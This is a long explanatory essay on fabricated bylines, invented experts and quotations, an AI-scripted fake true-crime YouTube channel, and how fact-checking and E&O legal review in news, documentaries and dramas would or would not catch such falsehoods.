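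Editors often suspect the same writer separately. In November 2025 Nicholas Hune-Brown, executive editor of the Toronto magazine *The Local*, investigated the freelance writer Victoria Goldiee. A former editor at another publication told him that Hune-Brown was the third editor to ask about her in a couple of months, according to Futurism. When the *Mississippi Free Press* discovered in April 2026 that a columnist was not who he claimed to be, its opinion editor searched for the name alongside a company on the man's résumé. He found another editor who had already encountered the same deception and recognized it in time.

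After commissioning an article from Goldiee, Hune-Brown wondered how someone in Toronto had written for publications in so many parts of the world. He could find none of her work at the Canadian publications she named. A doctor she claimed to have interviewed for the article had not spoken to her, and neither had several people quoted in her earlier ones. *The Guardian* and three other publications removed her work.

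An impostor can also exploit a real writer's reputation. In June 2026 the magazine *Science* published an article about how the heartbeat affects the brain, under the name of Caroline Williams, an established British science journalist. The real author was an impostor who had offered Williams's articles as samples and dealt with editors and interviewees only by email. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline* (2026), editors at several other magazines separately told Williams about odd messages from "her", and she posted a warning on LinkedIn. An editor at *Science* saw it in mid-September, and the magazine removed the article. Emailing Williams at an address she had published herself would probably have exposed the impostor, but looking up her past work would not have, because that work was genuine.

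Software can spread false information without any editor's decision. In AlgorithmWatch's *An AI slop farm stole my identity*, a journalist describes how their name appeared on articles at ArchZine, a site that publishes large quantities of automatically generated material. Google News picked up the articles, and they then appeared on the journalist's profile at Muck Rack, a service that automatically compiles reporters' work. From there they reached ChatGPT's answers about the journalist, returning the false byline to an AI system. Anyone who checked those answers against Muck Rack would have found the same false information in both.

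### Experts for hire

Reporters who need a quick comment often post a request on a journalist response service, a website where PR firms and experts reply. The expert gets publicity, and the expert's employer may get a link from a respected news site, which can move the employer's website up in search results. In April 2025 Press Gazette found that many of the experts British and American outlets had quoted through these services were fake or doubtful, as Tobitt's list records. Companies selling vapes, sex toys, CBD oil and essay-writing services appeared to be behind some of them. Publishers removed or amended dozens of stories.

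In *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content* (2026), Waugh reported that three more experts, all widely published, seemed not to exist. "Dr Eleni Nicolaou" then appeared in the media more than 30 times within a few months, according to Waugh's *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated* (2026). She commented on sunlight for Tom's Guide, home offices for *Forbes* and retirement for *Parade*, and was also quoted in *Glamour*, *Vice* and Netmums. She was supposedly an art therapist from Cyprus and the "expert in residence" at Davincified, a website that sells paint-by-numbers kits. Waugh found no sign that she had a practice, and all her online profiles led back to Davincified. Qwoted, the response service that listed her, removed her after her details proved false.

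Fewer than thirty editors may have assessed her, even though she appeared thirty times. Yahoo's article about the "15-minute sunlight rule" has nearly the same web address as the one at Tom's Guide and looks like a republished copy. A reporter who searched for her name would still have seen both, along with *Forbes* and *Vice*, and might reasonably have assumed that other journalists knew her.

There is a plain financial motive for inventing some experts and writers. Waugh (2026), in *Tech websites remove articles after failing to verify journalists exist*, describes four finance and technology writers whose work had appeared in *Forbes*, *Entrepreneur*, *Information Age* and *The Next Web*. None of the publications could verify who they were. All four had repeatedly written favourably about cryptocurrency launches, and several had promoted coins linked to one PR agency, including a coin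 that later collapsed and cost investors money. *Press Gazette* had already raised questions about four other finance writers with more than 1,000 articles between them, and three months later none had come forward. In these cases a false name would have been useful whether or not AI wrote the articles, because readers take a journalist's praise more seriously than an advertisement.

### Invented staff at real organisations

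Somebody had made a profile for Nicolaou, but some sites quote people who don't exist at all outside the article. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, employs many people who comment publicly on privacy and technology, so a quotation from one of them in a news story is unremarkable. In June 2026 EFF reported that News-USA Today, a site with no connection to the newspaper *USA Today*, had quoted five nonexistent EFF experts in two months. EFF tried to contact the site and got no answer. On 9 June the site published another story, which quoted an invented EFF executive director named "Jared Cohen".

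A year earlier, EFF had found made-up remarks credited to its real staff. WinBuzzer, a technology news site, quoted EFF's Corynne McSherry on a copyright lawsuit and linked to an article she had never written. The site's founder and editor-in-chief, Markus Kasanmascheff, used the fabricated quotation in three articles over two months. When EFF wrote to him, he admitted that the quotations were false and said he had relied too much on AI tools, which he used for "research/source analysis/citations". Few people who run automated or partly automated news sites have been so open.

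In October 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research group at Columbia University, set up an AI agent to search news alerts for mentions of the center's research. Within a week the agent was finding sites that quoted "Dr. Emily Bell" about Grokipedia, Elon Musk's AI-written encyclopedia. Bell directs the center, but she has no doctorate and had said none of it. Columbia Journalism Review's *When the Pink-Slime Researchers Become the Pink Slime* (2025) names three sites that gave her the title. The shared mistake suggests that the articles were not independent, but it doesn't show whether the sites copied one another or used models that tend to give her the same false title.

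One of those articles carried the byline of John M. Anderson, formerly of the *Washington Post* and *Politico*. A real John Anderson had worked at both but had nothing to do with the site. The center also found a technology company's website that cited statistics from Tow Center reports that were never published. Here the supporting details were invented too, but a reader who doubted the quotation and looked up Bell, the center and the supposed reporter would find that all three were real.

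The Tow Center had no reason to think that any of these sites had many readers. A small readership would limit the immediate harm, but someone searching for Bell's views may still find the articles later and use the quotations.

### What editors can prove

Headlines about these cases tend to merge three separate claims: that a writer gave a false name, that an article contains invented people, and that AI wrote the text. The evidence for the third is usually the weakest.

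| Case | Established | Less certain |
|---|---|---|
| Reading list | Ten of 15 books do not exist; Buscaglia admits using AI | How much of the wording came from AI |
| Blanchard | Two writing samples were other people's papers; *Wired* withdrew its article as fabricated | That AI wrote the articles, which *Wired* concluded from their details and the writer's emails |
| Business Insider's other essays | Contradictory biographies in at least one case | AI use, which the publication had not determined |
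| Robson | The sites could not verify who he was | That AI generated the persona, which the sites think likely |
| Nicolaou | Details on Qwoted were false | That nobody of that name exists; that AI made her portrait and comments |
| *Science* impostor | The author was not Caroline Williams | AI use, which rests on a detector |
| WinBuzzer | Quotations were false; the editor admits AI use | Very little |
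| News-USA Today | Six supposed EFF staff do not exist | AI use, which the site has neither confirmed nor denied |

Waugh's headline says that Nicolaou "is AI-generated", but the article makes a weaker claim. Press Gazette could not verify that she exists, and its analysis suggests that AI produced her portrait and much of her output. A company employee could also have written the comments without AI, under an invented name. Journalists were inventing people long before chatbots existed.

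AI-text detectors can only help determine whether a person or an AI wrote a passage, which does not settle whether the passage is true. The two tools that *Wired* used classified a false story with untraceable interviewees as human writing. Pangram flagged the pitch and first draft of the *Science* article as AI-generated, although the article was accurate.

The result at *Wired* may mean that the tools missed AI text, or that the magazine's editors rewrote enough of it to disguise its origin. Or a person may have written the article and invented the interviewees without much help. *Wired* reached its verdict in other ways, and nothing it has published entirely rules out this last possibility.

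Even when a good AI detector clears a pitch, an editor shouldn't treat the result as proof that a writer did the work. For example, a magazine might receive 1,000 pitches, half of them written by AI, and use a detector that flags 80% of the AI pitches and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. The detector would flag 400 AI pitches and only five human ones, so the editor could take a flag seriously. But it would also clear 100 AI pitches along with 495 human ones, so about one in six of the cleared pitches would be AI-written.

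A correct suspicion of AI use may also uncover only a breach of the publication's rules. In March 2026 the Australian site Crikey removed four articles by Jo Tarnawsky, a former chief of staff to the country's deputy prime minister. She was a real person writing under her own name, and said she had used ChatGPT to proofread and suggest better phrasing. Crikey bans such use but admitted it had not sent her its guidelines. No one appears to have found an invented fact in the articles.

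### Identity checks and unknown writers

Outlets have responded mainly by checking writers and their sources more closely. Business Insider says it now verifies contributors more strictly. *The Grind*, a Toronto magazine, delayed an issue in June 2025 after finding that one writer had made up the people and places in an article about local restaurants and that AI had probably written seven other commissioned pieces. When its editors questioned the writers about their sources, some replied with fake phone numbers and broken links. The magazine now vets new writers, checks facts in early drafts and uses AI-detection software. Sophia Epstein, a former editor at the technology magazine *Digital Frontier*, began asking writers to provide identification for the people they interviewed.

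Payment details exposed both Blanchard and the false columnist in Mississippi, where the name on the invoice did not match the byline. Checking these details takes little extra work because publications have to pay writers anyway, but *Wired* did so only after the article had appeared. Asking for them when commissioning an article would have raised suspicion before publication, but it would also make work harder for honest writers who use a pseudonym or lack an ordinary bank account.

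Confirming that a writer is a real person does not show that the reporting is real. *Undark*, an American science magazine, received an elaborate pitch about a Vietnam War recruitment scheme and asked the author for a video call. She eventually agreed to speak by phone. She was a young woman, perhaps a child, who said she was in Pakistan. She would have passed a passport check, but a few questions showed that she did not know the material in her own pitch. Hune-Brown also reached Goldiee by phone and suspected that she was lying in every answer. Asking the people she had quoted whether they had ever spoken to her settled the matter.

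Calling interviewees is the most useful check here because it can expose an invented person, an invented quotation or a writer who never did the work, whatever software was involved. But it takes time that editors lack when their inboxes are full of AI-written proposals. An editor who can't investigate everyone could buy only from writers with a known record. That would bring back the trust cascade, since Blanchard and Robson were building such records and the false Caroline Williams had stolen one.

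Invented writers also hurt real beginners. Brendan Maher, features editor at *Nature*, told *Columbia Journalism Review* that he now has to distrust anyone new who approaches him, and that he hates the harm to junior people most. The opinion editor in Mississippi regretted having to treat new writers with the same suspicion. For 15 years, Hune-Brown had told journalism students that a brilliant pitch could open doors for an unknown writer, because editors could see the writer's ability on the page. He had built his own career that way. He told The Local that a pitch may now have no connection to the person who sends it.

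Established writers can lose work as well. After the *Science* affair, the real Caroline Williams wondered how many editors had put her name on a mental list of people to avoid. She cannot find out, because editors who ignore a suspicious email seldom tell the person whose name is on it.

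## An AI-written true crime series on YouTube

Over about a year, the man behind the YouTube channel True Crime Case Files posted more than 150 videos about murders that never happened. He wrote the scripts partly with ChatGPT, added AI-generated portraits and a synthetic narrator, and presented the stories as real. Margaux Blanchard had needed an editor's approval, but anyone can publish a documentary on YouTube without it. He also knew from the start that his stories were false, unlike most of the journalists in the earlier cases, who had failed to check what a chatbot gave them.

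### From labelled parody to undisclosed fiction

The creator spoke to the reporter Henry Larson, first for 404 Media and then for NPR. 404 Media's *A ‘True Crime’ Documentary Series Has Millions of Views* gave the creator the pseudonym Paul. Larson reports in NPR's *The biggest plot twist in a viral 'true crime' story?* that Paul spent much of the pandemic watching the American true crime programme *Dateline* with his family. He learned its formula, in which a scandalous affair leads to a brutal crime and then a dramatic trial. Around the same time, he began experimenting with ChatGPT.

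Paul's first AI films were short parodies of Hallmark Channel romantic comedies, and he labelled each one as AI-generated. He told NPR that the best of them got perhaps 20 views, while Futurism reports little more than 100 views per video. He concluded that the word "AI" drove people away. In January 2024 he started True Crime Case Files without the label, and the channel grew to about 100,000 subscribers.

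His experience is weak evidence about labels because at the same time he moved from a niche joke to a very popular genre, gave his videos more lurid titles and made them about five times as long. He also admits that the AI tools he used for the parodies were limited. One creator interviewed for *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of how people credit AI use on social media, shared his worry. That creator had not disclosed AI edits to magazine images, partly for fear that viewers would scroll past. Another participant said explicit labels did not undermine trust.

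Paul told 404 Media that ChatGPT generated about half of the scripts and he wrote the rest. He often uploaded two or three videos a week and made enough to live on. Gizmodo's *An AI-Generated ‘True Crime’ Series Has Millions of Views* notes that some videos had only a few hundred views and others tens or hundreds of thousands.

### The murder in Littleton

On 30 July 2024 Paul posted "Husband's Secret Gay Love Affair with Step Son Ends in Grisly Murder". For 25 minutes, the narrator told a story in which Harrison Engelbert, a 21-year-old student, killed his stepfather Richard, an estate agent in Littleton, near Denver, in 2014. In the story, Harrison was convicted of second-degree murder by a jury and sentenced to 25 years in prison without parole. The narrator also said the case had drawn local and national media attention.

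The video drew almost two million views and 8,000 comments. Some viewers contacted the *Denver Post*, and a few were angry that it had never covered such a horrific case. Elizabeth Hernandez, the reporter who looked into the claim, had worked at the paper in 2014 and thought she would have remembered the murder.

She published her findings in August, and the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted them as *A 'true crime' video about a man's 'secret affair'*. Police in Littleton had not investigated any such crime or dealt with anyone named in the video. The district attorney's office found none of the names in Colorado's court records, and the state prison system listed no Harrison Engelbert. A web search turned up no coverage from 2014. The narrator first placed the murder on Bleak Street, which does not exist in Littleton, and later on Oak Street. Richard's wife had supposedly abandoned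 a campaign for school superintendent, which is not an elected post in Colorado.

It is usually hard to prove that something never happened, but a murder conviction should leave records with the police, the courts and the prisons. Finding no record in any of the three is therefore close to proof that there was no conviction.

A second video, about a man in Fort Collins who killed his wife, had reached 200,000 views. The district attorney there, Gordon McLaughlin, said it did not refer to a real case and did not seem to be based on one, according to a local news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Viral video about Littleton murder is fake, law enforcement says* (2024).

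### Why the stories looked like documentaries

Larson found the AI easy to spot. The people in the portraits had glossy skin and perfect teeth, and the voice sounded artificial. But most commenters discussed the case as if it were real, and some suggested theories that the police had supposedly missed. Larson describes these reactions in *can AI create ‘ethical’ true crime?* (2025), an episode of the technology podcast Killswitch.

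The videos closely followed the conventions of true crime. A deep, authoritative voice introduced each victim and suspect over a portrait, before the picture changed to suburban houses or police cars. The narrator gave exact details, such as an arrest made just before noon on 4 July 2014, and named the detective and the district attorney. In an ordinary documentary, such details suggest that somebody read a police report or interviewed an official. Nobody asked Paul to show where his facts came from, as lawyers and insurers often require producers of commissioned documentaries to do.

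The police, the prosecutor and the neighbours in the story all supported the same account because Paul and ChatGPT had written them. The story also used invented media coverage as support, but viewers could check whether that coverage existed.

The low budget probably did little to make the series less believable. A viewer would not expect much footage of a ten-year-old murder, so a film made entirely of still photographs could seem normal. Viewers outside Colorado also had no reason to notice that the houses looked nothing like those in Littleton.

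Paul told Larson that he deleted as many comments calling the stories fake as he could, so a new viewer who wondered whether the case was real would mostly have seen comments from people who took it seriously.

### The creator's defence

Paul says he meant attentive viewers to see through the stories. He included bizarre plot details and outlandish names, such as Detective James Cattle and a neighbour called Luby Johnson-Guntz in the Littleton video. But real true crime is also full of bizarre details, which are much of its appeal, so they are weak clues that a story is fake. Language models also make mistakes, so Bleak Street could have been a planted clue or a model's mistake that Paul never noticed. Paul also deleted comments from viewers who had worked out the truth, which seems inconsistent with wanting them to do so.

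His main defence is that ordinary true crime turns the suffering of real families into entertainment, while his stories satisfy the same appetite without hurting anyone. He calls himself "the vegan alternative to true crime". He also says he wanted viewers to ask why it mattered to them that the murders were real.

Charlie Shunick has experienced the harm Paul describes. A stranger abducted and murdered her sister Mickey in 2012, and she estimates that people have since made thousands of videos, documentaries and podcasts about the case. But she thinks Paul is no better while he pretends his stories are true. She now advocates for missing people, whose families often struggle to get the police or the media to answer a message, and it infuriates her that reporters and police have to spend time on invented cases.

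On Killswitch, the true crime podcasters Bob Motta and Lauren Bright Pacheco disagreed with Paul, though Motta granted he had a point about creators who merely retell other people's programmes for money. Pacheco worried that invented suffering uses up sympathy that real victims need. McLaughlin, the district attorney, feared that fake cases could lead people to doubt real victims, or genuine photographs and video shown in court.

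Paul's argument about victims justifies making up a murder, but not hiding that he did. Crime novels also spare real families, and their readers know they are fiction. His wish to make viewers question their interest in real murders is a better reason for the deception, but it could work only if he eventually told them the truth. He never did so on the channel, and most people who watched the Littleton video may never have read the reporting that exposed it.

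Constant stories of suburban murder might make people more worried about crime whether or not the murders are real, so this objection would apply even if he had labelled the videos. Larson points out that Americans tend to believe crime is rising although violent crime has fallen for decades, and cites a 2003 study in which people who watched violent television news were more worried about crime. That association alone doesn't show that the programmes caused the worry, because anxious people may also choose to watch more of them.

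### History videos that nobody seems to have checked

AI-made documentaries can also spread false statements when nobody intends to deceive viewers about the facts. A 404 Media reporter who listens to YouTube videos to fall asleep woke at about three in the morning because the narrator had started making a long "FEEEEE" noise. The two-hour video, which had 2.3 million views, was supposed to explain how medieval peasants survived cold nights. Just before the noise, the narrator had been talking about Anne Boleyn, a sixteenth-century English queen, and just after it, the narrator was talking about the American colonies in the 1770s.

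The channel was Sleepless Historian. 404 Media's *AI Generated 'Boring History' Videos Are Flooding YouTube* lists several similar channels, including Boring History Bites, The Snoozetorian and Dreamoria. Most of their videos ran over three hours, and one channel had been broadcasting continuously for weeks.

A three-hour script read at an ordinary pace of about 150 words a minute has about 27,000 words, a third of a typical book. A person who publishes several of these a week cannot check every date and name in them. One false statement per thousand words would mean 27 errors in each video, though that rate is only an illustration, because nobody seems to have published a count of the errors in these videos. The glitch at least suggests that nobody listened to the whole recording before uploading it. Many listeners are trying to fall asleep, so they are unlikely to look anything up.

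Pete Kelly, who runs the channel History Time, told 404 Media that he might spend six months on a video, while someone using AI can now make one in a day. He said that the AI videos are inaccurate and that their pictures are often completely wrong, though he has a stake in the matter because he competes with these channels. He also argues that the AI videos repeat what is already on the internet, while he works from academic journals and books, many of them not online. The result is a simplified past in which viewers cannot tell where a claim came from, even if every claim is true.

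AI images raise a further problem because a realistic picture of a room has to show particular clothes, furniture and faces, whether or not there is any evidence for them. A narrator can leave out what nobody knows. Established broadcasters now use AI images too, and Warkus (2026), in *Wenn die Wahrheit egal ist*, criticises their use in German history programmes such as *Terra X*. He begins with a smoky Boston tavern in December 1773, where men in capes and three-cornered hats plot against the British by candlelight. The scene looks plausible, but he argues that such images reflect popular culture more than the events they are supposed to show.

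In August 2026, a Chinese news report, 经视直播's *5分钟就能用AI生成1条伪史视频 赛博伪史乱象该管管了*, described short AI-generated videos that present deliberately false history, such as the claim that the Chinese people descend from gods who came from the moon. A reporter made a similar video in under five minutes. Nearly all such videos carried an AI label, but many commenters still believed them. Viewers may understand from the label that the pictures were made with AI without concluding that the story is false.

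### What YouTube did

True Crime Case Files stayed on YouTube for about five months after the *Denver Post* exposed its most popular video. In January 2025 Larson asked YouTube for comment, and a few days later the company deleted the channel along with three or four of Paul's others. A spokesperson cited several violations, including of the rule against sexualizing minors, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube shuts down “true crime” channel that was all AI lies*. Paul disputes this and says all his characters were adults.

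So the company's stated reason was neither the use of AI nor the false claim that the murders were real. Paul kept publishing the stories as podcasts, and in May 2025 they were still on Spotify with advertisements. Other YouTube channels had copied his format and some of his exact titles.

YouTube has also said it will crack down on "mass produced" videos, for example by cutting off their advertising income, but none of the people 404 Media interviewed about the history channels had noticed any difference. The company has acted against some AI-generated news channels. It suspended most of those described in *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* (2025), by the disinformation research group DFRLab, but only after their videos had passed five million views. DFRLab later found 26 channels that mixed real news about the war in Ukraine and other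 conflicts with invented events, such as the complete destruction of the port of Mykolaiv. On 23 March 2026, 23 of them were still active, according to DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views*.

Other platforms have also acted after reporters contacted them. A TikTok video about "Jenny Talia", supposedly a serial killer in 1940s Nebraska, had more than 19 million views and a million likes. Her name is a crude pun when read aloud. According to Luck in *AI adds cruel twist to 'true crime' genre*, TikTok labelled the video as AI-generated after the British radio station LBC asked about it. Journalists are most likely to hear about the removals they prompted, and a platform may take down many other videos without announcing it, so cases like this can make it look as if platforms act only when journalists ask.

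### How many people believed it

No study seems to have measured what viewers of True Crime Case Files believed afterwards. The view count doesn't show this, because it includes people who laughed at the story, stopped watching after a minute or played the video twice. The video had 8,000 comments and almost two million views, or about one comment for every 250 views, and Paul had already deleted many of the sceptical comments.

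The emails to the *Denver Post* are better evidence, since some senders believed the story enough to complain. However, there were few emails, and other senders wrote only to say that the video was weird.

Research on other AI-made media also shows that it is hard to infer belief from comments. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analysed the 106 most-liked comments on a post containing an AI-generated political recording from Sudan and found that only 10.3% mentioned AI. Many people rejected the post because it conflicted with their politics. Some believed the recording but disagreed with the poster's account of it, so a hostile comment could come from someone who had been fooled.

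Large view totals for whole networks need similar care. The Ukraine channels DFRLab examined had more than 1.8 billion views, counted over each channel's entire lifetime. Several channels were years old, and DFRLab thinks their owners may have converted them to AI content only in 2025, so some of the views may come from earlier, unrelated videos.

### Whether anyone repeated the murder as fact

When Hernandez searched for the Engelbert case, she found dozens of imitation YouTube videos, TikToks and web pages summarizing Paul's original. A viewer trying to confirm the story could have mistaken this circular reporting for independent support. But no newspaper or established podcast is known to have reported the murder as fact, and nobody seems to have documented a chatbot doing so. The local paper received the story as a tip and checked it before printing anything.

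Fox News covered other AI-made videos as real before correcting its story, according to Greene (2026), in *AI Accounts Are Inventing Fake Black History and Teaching It to Millions*. The videos spread on TikTok in November 2025 and showed Black women boasting that they sold their food benefits for cash. The women did not exist; users had made the videos with Sora, OpenAI's video generator.

Even articles exposing the Littleton video have introduced an error. Futurism wrote that the stepfather killed the stepson, but in Paul's story the stepson killed the stepfather. Still, anyone who searches for the Engelberts today can find reports that the murder never happened. Paul's less popular stories received far less scrutiny, so a search for one of their invented victims might lead to a podcast episode or a copied video with no correction.

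## Fact-checking in film and television compared with news

Unlike the creator of True Crime Case Files, a producer who makes a documentary or drama for a broadcaster has to satisfy several people before it airs, usually including a lawyer. These reviewers may spend months on a programme, whereas a daily newspaper has hours for a story. But they spend much of that time looking for statements that could lead to a lawsuit, and many false statements carry no legal risk.

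### One sentence in four routines

Suppose a draft contains this sentence: "In March 1974 the town engineer, Ellen Marsh, warned the council that the bridge would 'not last ten winters'." Suppose also that Marsh and the bridge are real, but a chatbot invented the warning, and the council's minutes show she never gave it. Whether anyone checks the minutes depends on whether the draft is for a film, a television programme or a news story.

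At a daily newspaper or news site, the reporter is responsible for checking the sentence, usually within hours, by consulting the minutes or an old news report, or by calling the council. An editor then reads the story and queries anything that looks doubtful. Editors seldom repeat the research, so a plausible quotation in the reporter's notes can be published unchecked, as happened at Ars Technica. If someone later finds the error, the outlet changes the article and adds a note. A broadcaster may read out a correction or publish one online, sometimes over a single word. In *Corrections and Clarifications* (2025), the BBC admits that Radio 4's *Today* programme wrongly suggested that Tom Dolphin, chair of the British Medical Association, had used the word "sentimental" about wanting to spend Christmas with loved ones.

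Some magazines employ fact-checkers who had no part in writing or editing the article. The writer notes a source for each statement in the draft and hands over notes, recordings and documents. Before publication, the checker goes through the draft line by line, reads the minutes and calls the people quoted. The checker would find that the minutes don't contain Marsh's warning, and the magazine would cut it. If an error survives, the magazine prints a correction in a later issue or adds a note online. This routine is the most likely of the four to catch a small false detail, provided the magazine uses it. *Wired* did not use it for Margaux Blanchard's article.

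A second check is most useful when it is independent of the first. If a writer misses one false statement in ten, and a checker who goes back to the original documents also misses one in ten, only one in a hundred gets past both. A checker who only compares the draft with the writer's notes will pass every fabrication already in those notes, so one in ten still gets through.

For a commissioned documentary, a researcher collects the facts, often months before filming, and keeps a file of sources. An archival producer finds old photographs, footage and recordings and checks that they are genuine. The film's producer writes the narration. Once a rough version is ready, the broadcaster's compliance staff, who check programmes against the law and the regulator's rules, ask for evidence for any claim that looks risky, and a lawyer may do the same. They would probably ask about Marsh's warning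 if it implied that named councillors had ignored a danger, but they might not if it only added atmosphere. They also depend on the production company's file, so they could miss a chatbot's quotation that the researcher had listed under "council minutes". After broadcast, the company can record a new line of narration or add a caption for repeats and streaming, but people who watched the first version may never learn of the change.

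A drama based on real events needs to be checked earlier, because changing a script is much cheaper than refilming a scene. The writer or a researcher prepares an annotated script, with notes that give the source of each factual statement and mark what the writer made up. A lawyer reads it before filming, questions weak sources and may ask the writer to change a name or a scene. The insurer's lawyer may then review the application for cover.

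The drama could keep an invented line for Marsh without being dishonest, because audiences expect made-up dialogue and the annotation can record it as such. Citing the minutes for words that are not in them would be an error. Once a drama is released, the person it describes may have to sue to get a correction. In 2021 the Georgian chess champion Nona Gaprindashvili sued Netflix over a claim in *The Queen's Gambit* that she had never faced men, although she had played dozens of them. Netflix settled the following year.

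### What errors and omissions insurance covers

Errors and omissions (E&O) insurance pays only when somebody brings a legal claim, not whenever a production gets a fact wrong. The media lawyers Beer, Levy and Rosini explain in a guide for documentary makers that these claims mainly concern defamation (a false statement that damages someone's reputation), privacy, copyright and trademarks. After the producer pays a deductible, the policy covers legal fees, damages and any settlement the insurer approves, up to a fixed limit.

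Most producers have to buy this insurance, because distributors and broadcasters can also be sued over a film and generally refuse to take one without proof that a policy covers them. A typical distribution contract requires cover of at least $1 million per claim and $3 million in total for three years, with a deductible of no more than $25,000. Beer and colleagues put the premium for such a policy at $2,500 or more.

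To get the policy, the producer and a lawyer must certify that they will follow the insurer's clearance procedures. During editing, the lawyer looks for potentially defamatory statements, copyrighted material used without a good legal defence, and names, faces, businesses and places that could lead to a claim. Application forms have a similar focus. One, *Multimedia Production E&O Application* (2011), requires producers to disclose past claims over privacy, intellectual property, defamation and stolen ideas. For a fiction film, insurers also recommend a script research report, according to the International Documentary Association's *Quick, I just got a distribution deal*. Such a report typically lists names and businesses in the script that might match real ones. Law Journal Newsletters' *Production Lawyer's Guide to Obtaining E&O Insurance, Preventing Litigation* (2008) points out that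 documentaries and fact-based dramas need further checks.

All this suggests that legal review looks mainly for defamation and rights problems, so a harmless falsehood can pass. In Britain and the United States, a dead person's family generally cannot sue for defamation on that person's behalf. If Marsh has died, a false quotation that makes her look wise or a wrong date for the meeting carries almost no legal risk.

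The cost of a lawsuit explains why a lawyer would concentrate on other sentences. Suppose the film also claims that a living contractor knowingly used cheap steel, and that this claim, if false, has a 2% chance of leading to a lawsuit costing $500,000. The expected cost is

0.02 × $500,000 = $10,000

so it is worth paying a lawyer for several hours to check it. The expected legal cost of Marsh's invented warning is close to zero, however many viewers believe it.

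Insurers also have little financial reason to ask whether a film will mislead its audience. According to Beer and colleagues, their policies usually exclude consumer fraud, deceptive trade practices and breaches of state or federal regulations, which are some of the main grounds on which misled viewers or a regulator might act.

Still, legal review can catch harmless errors. An annotated script should have a note for every factual statement, so a lawyer can see when even a harmless statement has no source. Some legal claims also don't require a damaged reputation. Doc Society's *Your Safer Film Guide* lists false light among the claims a policy covers. People can bring this American privacy claim over a misleading and offensive portrayal of themselves, so an invented quotation from a living person is riskier than one from Marsh.

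These checks may happen so late that errors are expensive to correct. The International Documentary Association advises producers to begin clearance work when they begin the film. But many independent producers think about insurance only when a distribution contract requires it, according to Beer and colleagues, and insurers may not offer cover until picture lock, when the edit is final. A producer who finds a false quotation at that stage has to reopen the finished edit.

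### Britain's rules for news and documentaries

In Britain, broadcasters also answer to a regulator, Ofcom, whose Broadcasting Code is stricter about accuracy in news than in other factual programmes. Section Five of the Code requires broadcasters to report news with "due accuracy", meaning accuracy appropriate to the subject and the type of programme. They should normally correct significant mistakes quickly and on air. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2025) describes how Channel 5 News broke both rules by wrongly reporting that Sergei and Yulia Skripal had died and taking more than a week to correct the report. The Skripals, a former Russian spy and his daughter, had survived a poisoning in Salisbury in 2018.

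Rule 2.2 in Ofcom's *Section two* covers documentaries. It requires that factual programmes and "portrayals of factual matters" must not "materially mislead the audience". That wording seems broad enough to cover a drama presented as a true story. However, the rule is in the part of the Code on harm and offence, and Ofcom explains in *Guidance Notes Section 2* (2017) that it is meant for misleading material that causes harm or offence, not for ordinary inaccuracy outside the news.

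If a news bulletin used Marsh's invented warning, the broadcaster would have reported something inaccurate and might have to correct it. In a documentary about the town's history, the same quotation would probably not breach rule 2.2, because few viewers would form a harmful false belief. It could breach the rule in a film arguing that the council had ignored warnings before people died, because the quotation would be important evidence for the film's main accusation.

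The BBC documentary *Gaza: How to Survive a Warzone*, made by HOYO Films, committed a serious breach of broadcasting rules that did not involve AI. Its narrator was a boy whose father was a deputy minister in the Hamas-run government, but the film did not mention this. In October 2025 Ofcom found the omission materially misleading because viewers lacked information that could have been highly relevant to how they judged the narrator (Mann, 2025, in *Ofcom*). Twenty complaints about the film had first gone through the BBC's own process.

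HOYO had known about the father before the broadcast, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. When a broadcaster's checks rely on what a production company passes on, an experienced compliance team can still miss a problem that the company knows about and doesn't report. An undisclosed chatbot quotation would be even harder to find, because the producer might not know that it was false.

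Broadcasters' own rules can be stricter than those of the regulator, Ofcom. *Section 3*, the accuracy section of the BBC's editorial guidelines, requires all output to be well sourced and based on sound evidence, though the standard for a historical documentary, for example, differs from that for news. It also requires producers to check facts and documents. If they can't verify something, they must usually tell the audience and name the source. A BBC documentary that included Marsh's warning would therefore break the BBC's rules even if Ofcom had no reason to act.

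The Code applies to television and radio services and to the BBC's on-demand programmes. A film on YouTube does not have to meet it.

### The reviews in the *Megalopolis* trailer

The film company Lionsgate released a trailer for Francis Ford Coppola's *Megalopolis* on 21 August 2024. The film had received mixed reviews at the Cannes Film Festival, and Lionsgate tried to use them to promote it by quoting harsh old reviews of Coppola's classics in the trailer. Supposedly, Pauline Kael of the *New Yorker* had called *The Godfather* "diminished by its artsiness", and Rex Reed had dismissed *Apocalypse Now* as "an embarrassing piece of trash".

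The film critic Bilge Ebiri reported in Vulture that the quotations in the *Megalopolis* trailer were not real. Pauline Kael loved *The Godfather* and did not use the words attributed to her in her March 1972 review, according to ABC News' *Trailer for Francis Ford Coppola’s ‘Megalopolis’ recalled over fabricated critics’ quotes*. Lionsgate withdrew the trailer the same day and apologised for an "inexcusable error in our vetting process". By then it had more than 1.3 million views on YouTube, according to Deccan Herald (2024).

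The *Megalopolis* trailer quoted Roger Ebert as calling Coppola's *Bram Stoker's Dracula* "a triumph of style over substance", but SlashFilm's *Lionsgate Deletes Francis Ford Coppola's Megalopolis Trailer After Unexpected Controversy* traces the phrase to his review of Tim Burton's *Batman*. Reports about the errors sometimes disagree. SlashFilm says the supposed Andrew Sarris quotation called *The Godfather* "sloppy" and "self-indulgent", while Screen Daily says it described *Apocalypse Now* that way.

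Two days after the recall, Lionsgate parted ways with Eddie Egan, the marketing consultant who had compiled the quotations. Unnamed sources told Screen Daily that AI-generated material was involved and that both Egan and the studio had believed the reviews were genuine. Egan did not respond to questions from Variety, so it is not known which tool he used or what he asked it. A Variety reporter asked ChatGPT for negative criticism of Coppola's work by well-known reviewers and got answers "strikingly similar" to the quotations in the trailer (*‘Megalopolis’ Trailer’s Fake Critic Quotes Were AI-Generated*, 2024).

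Variety's test supports the explanation that a chatbot invented the false quotations, but it came after news sites had printed them, so a chatbot that searched the web could have found them there. If it didn't search, the result is much stronger evidence. The request was also difficult for a system that tends to guess, because if Kael wrote no bad review of *The Godfather*, the correct answer was that there was nothing to quote.

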